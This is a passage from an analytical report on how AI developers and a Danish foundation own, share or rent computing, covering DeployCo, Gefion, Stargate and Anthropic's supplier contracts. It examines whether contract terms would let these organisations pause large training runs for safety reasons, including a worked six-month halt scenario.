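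OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety matters, but that rule doesn't automatically bind DeployCo's directors. OpenAI says in a press release that the venture's money will help accelerate its mission, but that statement is unlikely to create an enforceable duty. OpenAI has published neither DeployCo's charter nor the names of its directors, and its announcement contains no binding safety commitment for the venture.

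The ventures could also make it harder for their parent companies to delay a new model. OpenAI says DeployCo's engineers will build systems with its future capabilities in mind, and Anthropic's partners say Ode's systems will evolve as Claude improves. A client that had designed its operations around GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, would have been unhappy when OpenAI shelved the October release. The ventures can reduce this pressure by never promising a client a particular model or release date.

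OpenAI controls DeployCo, so it could close most of these gaps itself. It could write its usage policy into the venture's founding documents and give the Foundation's committee an explicit power to stop an installation. The investors might object if this made their returns less secure, but the guarantee gives them less reason to. Anthropic would probably need its partners' consent to do the same at Ode, and would have to offer them something in return because they already have the company they wanted.

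## Computing ventures: owning, sharing or renting the machines

If Anthropic refuses to let Ode use Claude for a project, Ode can look for another model, but Anthropic would find it much harder to replace the computers that train and run Claude. Other companies own nearly all of them. A mission-driven organisation can own its computers, share them with partners or rent them, and that choice affects whether it can stop a dangerous use and what it must keep paying if it does. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns most of the company behind a Danish supercomputer called Gefion. OpenAI planned to share data centres with partners through a venture called Stargate. Anthropic rents from several suppliers, some of which compete with it.

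### Gefion: a foundation that owns the machine

The Gefion supercomputer started up in October 2024 with 1,528 Nvidia H100 chips, which developers use to train and run AI models. It belongs to the Danish Centre for AI Innovation (DCAI), a company that the Novo Nordisk Foundation created with Denmark's state investment fund, EIFO. The foundation committed about 600 million kroner (roughly $87 million at the time) towards the initial costs, and EIFO paid 100 million for 15% of the company, according to the foundation's *Denmark's first AI supercomputer is now operational*. EIFO's stake therefore roughly matched its share of the funding, about a seventh. The foundation presumably holds the other 85%, since DCAI (2024) names no third owner.

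DCAI is an ordinary Danish limited company, so the foundation has limited liability. Shareholders normally elect the board by simple majority, so the foundation can choose every director unless the company's articles reserve a seat for EIFO. Changing the articles usually takes two thirds of the votes, which the foundation also has. EIFO's 15% lets it block certain changes that hurt shareholders, such as diverting their dividends to outsiders, because Danish law requires nine tenths of the votes for these. EIFO also can't be forced to sell its stake, because only an owner with more than nine tenths can force out a minority.

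Under Danish law, the foundation is an enterprise foundation, meaning that it runs a business or controls a company that does. It has no shareholders who could dismiss its board for refusing a profitable customer. The Danish Business Authority supervises the board but doesn't normally question its business decisions. The foundation could therefore refuse a risky project access to Gefion without the state's permission, even though a state fund owns part of the company.

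Gefion is open to universities, companies and public bodies. More than 50 applicants proposed pilot projects within three weeks. DCAI chose six, including a weather prediction model from the Danish Meteorological Institute, a genomic model from the University of Copenhagen and an AI care assistant from the start-up Teton. DCAI can set conditions in its contracts with users, such as requiring a safety test before anyone trains a model on human viruses. But its stated purpose is to speed up AI research and innovation "across all organisations and industries", which gives its directors a reason to accept almost every user. If the foundation wanted the directors to refuse dangerous work, it would do better to write that into DCAI's articles than to rely on them inferring it from the purpose.

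The founders intended DCAI to reinvest its revenue in the centre. The foundation wasn't expecting dividends, so refusing a customer would cost it less, though the centre would have less to spend on new chips. The sums are also tiny next to the foundation's stake in Novo Nordisk. Even if Gefion earned nothing and the foundation lost all 600 million kroner, the foundation could carry on with its other work.

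Owning the machine doesn't make DCAI fully independent. Gefion sits in a data centre owned by Digital Realty, an international landlord, and runs on Nvidia's chips and software. It is also small compared with the machines that leading AI developers use. Anthropic rents the whole capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, over 140 times as many as Gefion has. A foundation can afford a national research computer out of its own money, but probably not the machines that a leading AI developer needs.

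### Stargate: a plan to share

OpenAI needs computing on that larger scale, and in January 2025 it announced that it would share the cost. It described Stargate as a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders would be OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. SoftBank would be responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, would be chairman.

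The statement gave no shareholdings. The Information reported that SoftBank and OpenAI would each invest $19 billion and own 40%, while Oracle and MGX would together invest about $7 billion. That comes to about $45 billion, so the partners would have had to raise more than half of the first $100 billion from lenders or other investors.

If votes had followed those shares, with Oracle and MGX holding 10% each, OpenAI would have needed either SoftBank or both smaller partners to win a majority. It could presumably have decided how to run the machines from day to day without a vote. But SoftBank could have held up a new site by declining to arrange the financing, and OpenAI could have refused to operate a site it disliked. This division of roles let each main partner block the other, which might help a safety-minded partner stop a project but would make it hard for either to build anything quickly.

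In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had not completed a deal for any data centre, and that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed over terms, including where to build. The Information reported in February 2026 that the partners had also argued over who would control the data centres, and that the joint company had not hired staff and was not developing any sites.

The companies' announcements describe steady progress. In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five new American sites, some to be developed with Oracle and others with SoftBank. In January 2026 OpenAI and SoftBank said they would each invest $500 million in SB Energy, a SoftBank company, which would build a data centre in Milam County, Texas, for OpenAI to lease. Both accounts can be true, because the partners could build a great deal through separate contracts without using the company they had announced.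 In September 2026 *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, still described Stargate as a $500 billion plan whose costs the four partners expected to share. In practice, the name seems to cover a collection of leases and supply agreements.

So OpenAI appears to be mainly a tenant and customer at these sites, not a 40% owner. It doesn't need SoftBank's vote to stop a training run. But it must pay for the capacity it has ordered, and its power over the buildings depends on leases that the companies have not published in full.

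### What Anthropic has agreed to rent

Anthropic's position as a customer is much better documented, because it had to describe its contracts to investors. Observer reports that it had committed $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that an amendment filed on 2 November, when the total was $895.4 billion, scheduled about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030 and the rest between 2031 and 2045.

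The agreements differ most in how Anthropic can leave them. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), with a later figure for Google from Infobae. Some amounts are minimums and others are maximums.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent for equipment | Five-year leases | Only on a default |
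| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't put it right |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious, uncorrected breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | After a serious, uncorrected breach, or for capacity Microsoft doesn't deliver |
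| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After a serious, uncorrected breach or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time; otherwise only for Lambda's failures |

The listed ways out don't include slowing down for safety reasons. Anthropic can leave machines switched off, but it still owes Google and Amazon the minimum. Under the clause that Mint's *Explained* describes, if Anthropic committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon and used only $80 billion, it would have to pay Amazon the other $30 billion.

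About $213.8 billion of the total is less firm because it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, Infobae reports. Anthropic can also refuse to order more. It expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, and more than $20 billion with the chip maker AMD. The total excludes both sums because those deals have no fixed dollar commitments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Even so, Anthropic can leave the AMD deal only after a serious breach by AMD, Tom's Hardware reports.

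As a customer, Anthropic has no say in what its suppliers do with their other machines. It can decline to train a model on Google's chips, but it can't stop Google from training a similar model on other chips. An owner of the data centre could block that training, at least in that building.

### Slowing down while payments fall due

Anthropic appears able to afford a short slowdown. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, and its listing raised roughly another $100 billion. The total is more than three times what falls due in the following year.

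If Anthropic paused a large training run, it could use the spare computers to answer customers' requests, as long as they suited the work. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving customers, and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it had. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, at prices well above those in its long contracts.

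Using the spare machines to serve customers during a pause might pay for itself. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of the year and brought in $16.3 billion, nearly seven dollars for each dollar of computing. Spare machines would cover their cost at about a seventh of that rate. The extra customers would probably be less profitable than the existing ones, and some existing ones might leave if a competitor released a better model during the pause. Even so, the common argument that a developer must keep training because it has paid for the computers seems weak for a pause of a few months.

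It is much stronger for a pause of several years. According to the 2 November figures, Anthropic will still owe nearly $378 billion after the first year's payments, due before the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, and it has costs other than computing. Its contracts therefore depend on a lot of growth. If customers lost interest in old models, the company would have to drop whatever commitments it could, raise new money or default on some of its contracts.

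A March 2026 deal could make a drop in sales more expensive for Anthropic. It lets the company pay some of its Broadcom rent by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that can be turned into shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. On the full $42 billion, the increase would be nearly $1.7 billion a year. The holder could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so $1 billion of debt would buy shares worth about $1.18 billion. The notes don't forbid a long halt, but a director who votes for one has to consider these terms.

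In October 2026, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a major supplier, must cover any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if Anthropic still owes $40 billion and the equipment sells for $20 billion, the guaranteed level is $29 billion, so Broadcom pays $9 billion and the lenders remain $11 billion short. The guarantee gives Broadcom a direct interest in whether Anthropic's revenue keeps growing.

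In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. But thezvi reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will not slow down alone, because it expects to lose to its rivals if it does. On the published numbers, Anthropic could afford to slow down alone for a few months, so its reluctance seems to come more from fear of its competitors than from the next year's costs.

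### What a supplier could do

SpaceX has the clearest power to withdraw. It owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, which makes Grok, a competitor to Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. Later amendments raised this to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. The higher figure is about twice what Anthropic spent each month on all its computing in the first half of the year.

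After each agreement's initial period, either company can end it for any reason with 90 days' notice. If one of them gave notice on the day each period ended, the agreements would stop in late April and late June 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said the short term was SpaceX's idea, because "we might need the compute back at some point" (Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). An unconfirmed note that circulated in November claimed the arrangement wouldn't last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

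Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026, but three months later SpaceX rented the company a whole data centre. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX therefore has a lot to lose if Anthropic leaves, but its finance chief said in October that new computing was paying for itself in less than a year, so SpaceX may well find other customers.

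Google, Amazon and Microsoft have less freedom to leave. Data Center Dynamics, which Infobae cites, describes their contracts as mostly non-cancellable except for serious breaches. But Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that the three companies had been unwilling to provide all the capacity it wanted because they increasingly saw it as a competitor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*.

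Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own customers. Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud services. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists Anthropic's concern that these companies could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing. A cloud company that disliked a safety delay could favour its own models without breaking a supply contract, and it would be hard to prove that the delay was the reason.

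A developer that expects to pause some day could ask for more contracts like SpaceX's, but it would have to accept that the supplier could leave too. A better term would let the developer postpone part of its minimum payments after a documented safety decision, perhaps for a fee. Suppliers might agree while other customers are waiting for the same machines, since they could rent out the unused capacity. However, a developer worried about the whole industry might not want a competitor to use that capacity.

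### A six-month halt

Suppose the Novo Nordisk Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic each decide that large training runs must stop from 1 January to 30 June 2027. At Gefion, a large run uses most of the machine for weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic would stop the training runs for their next leading models.

| | Gefion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | DCAI's board, which the foundation can normally replace | OpenAI's managers or board | Anthropic's managers, or four of its seven directors |
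| Who has no veto | EIFO, unless the articles give it one | SoftBank and Oracle, as partners in computing | Google, Amazon, SpaceX and the other suppliers |
| Payments that continue | Hosting, electricity and staff, plus any compensation to customers | Rent and contracted computing | About $35 billion, if the year's payments are spread evenly |
| Who may use the spare machines | Researchers with smaller projects | OpenAI, to serve its users; others depend on unpublished contracts | Anthropic, to serve its customers; SpaceX can reuse its machines after a contract ends |

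To halt work on Gefion, the foundation may have to overrule its own appointees. DCAI's directors owe their duties to DCAI, so they could object that a halt would break customers' contracts and harm the company. The foundation could then call a shareholders' meeting and replace them. It would be easier to announce in advance which work is forbidden and write that into every new contract. The foundation could keep that work off the machine for as long as it liked, but a university that wanted to train a large model could rent computing elsewhere.

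The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Spread evenly, that is $30 billion during a six-month halt, though payments probably start lower while Oracle builds. If Stargate had become the joint company its founders described, OpenAI might also have had to argue with SoftBank over whether to rent the machines left spare by the halt to someone else. As a customer, OpenAI can simply use them for ChatGPT. If OpenAI's managers refused to halt, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee might lack the power to make them.

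Anthropic could save very little by ending its two agreements with SpaceX. Even if it gave notice as early as possible, one agreement would end about two months before the halt was over, and the other would end in the halt's last days. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, six months would cost up to $18.6 billion, much of which is probably already included in the $35 billion. Ending the agreements would also leave Anthropic with less computing when it wanted to resume training in July.

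Giving notice could also defeat the purpose of the halt. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the sites it also rents to Anthropic (quoted in Willison 2026). Once Anthropic's contract ended, SpaceX could train Grok on the chips Anthropic had been renting. If Anthropic wants to reduce dangerous training worldwide, and not only its own, it would do better to keep renting the machines and use them to serve customers until the halt is over.
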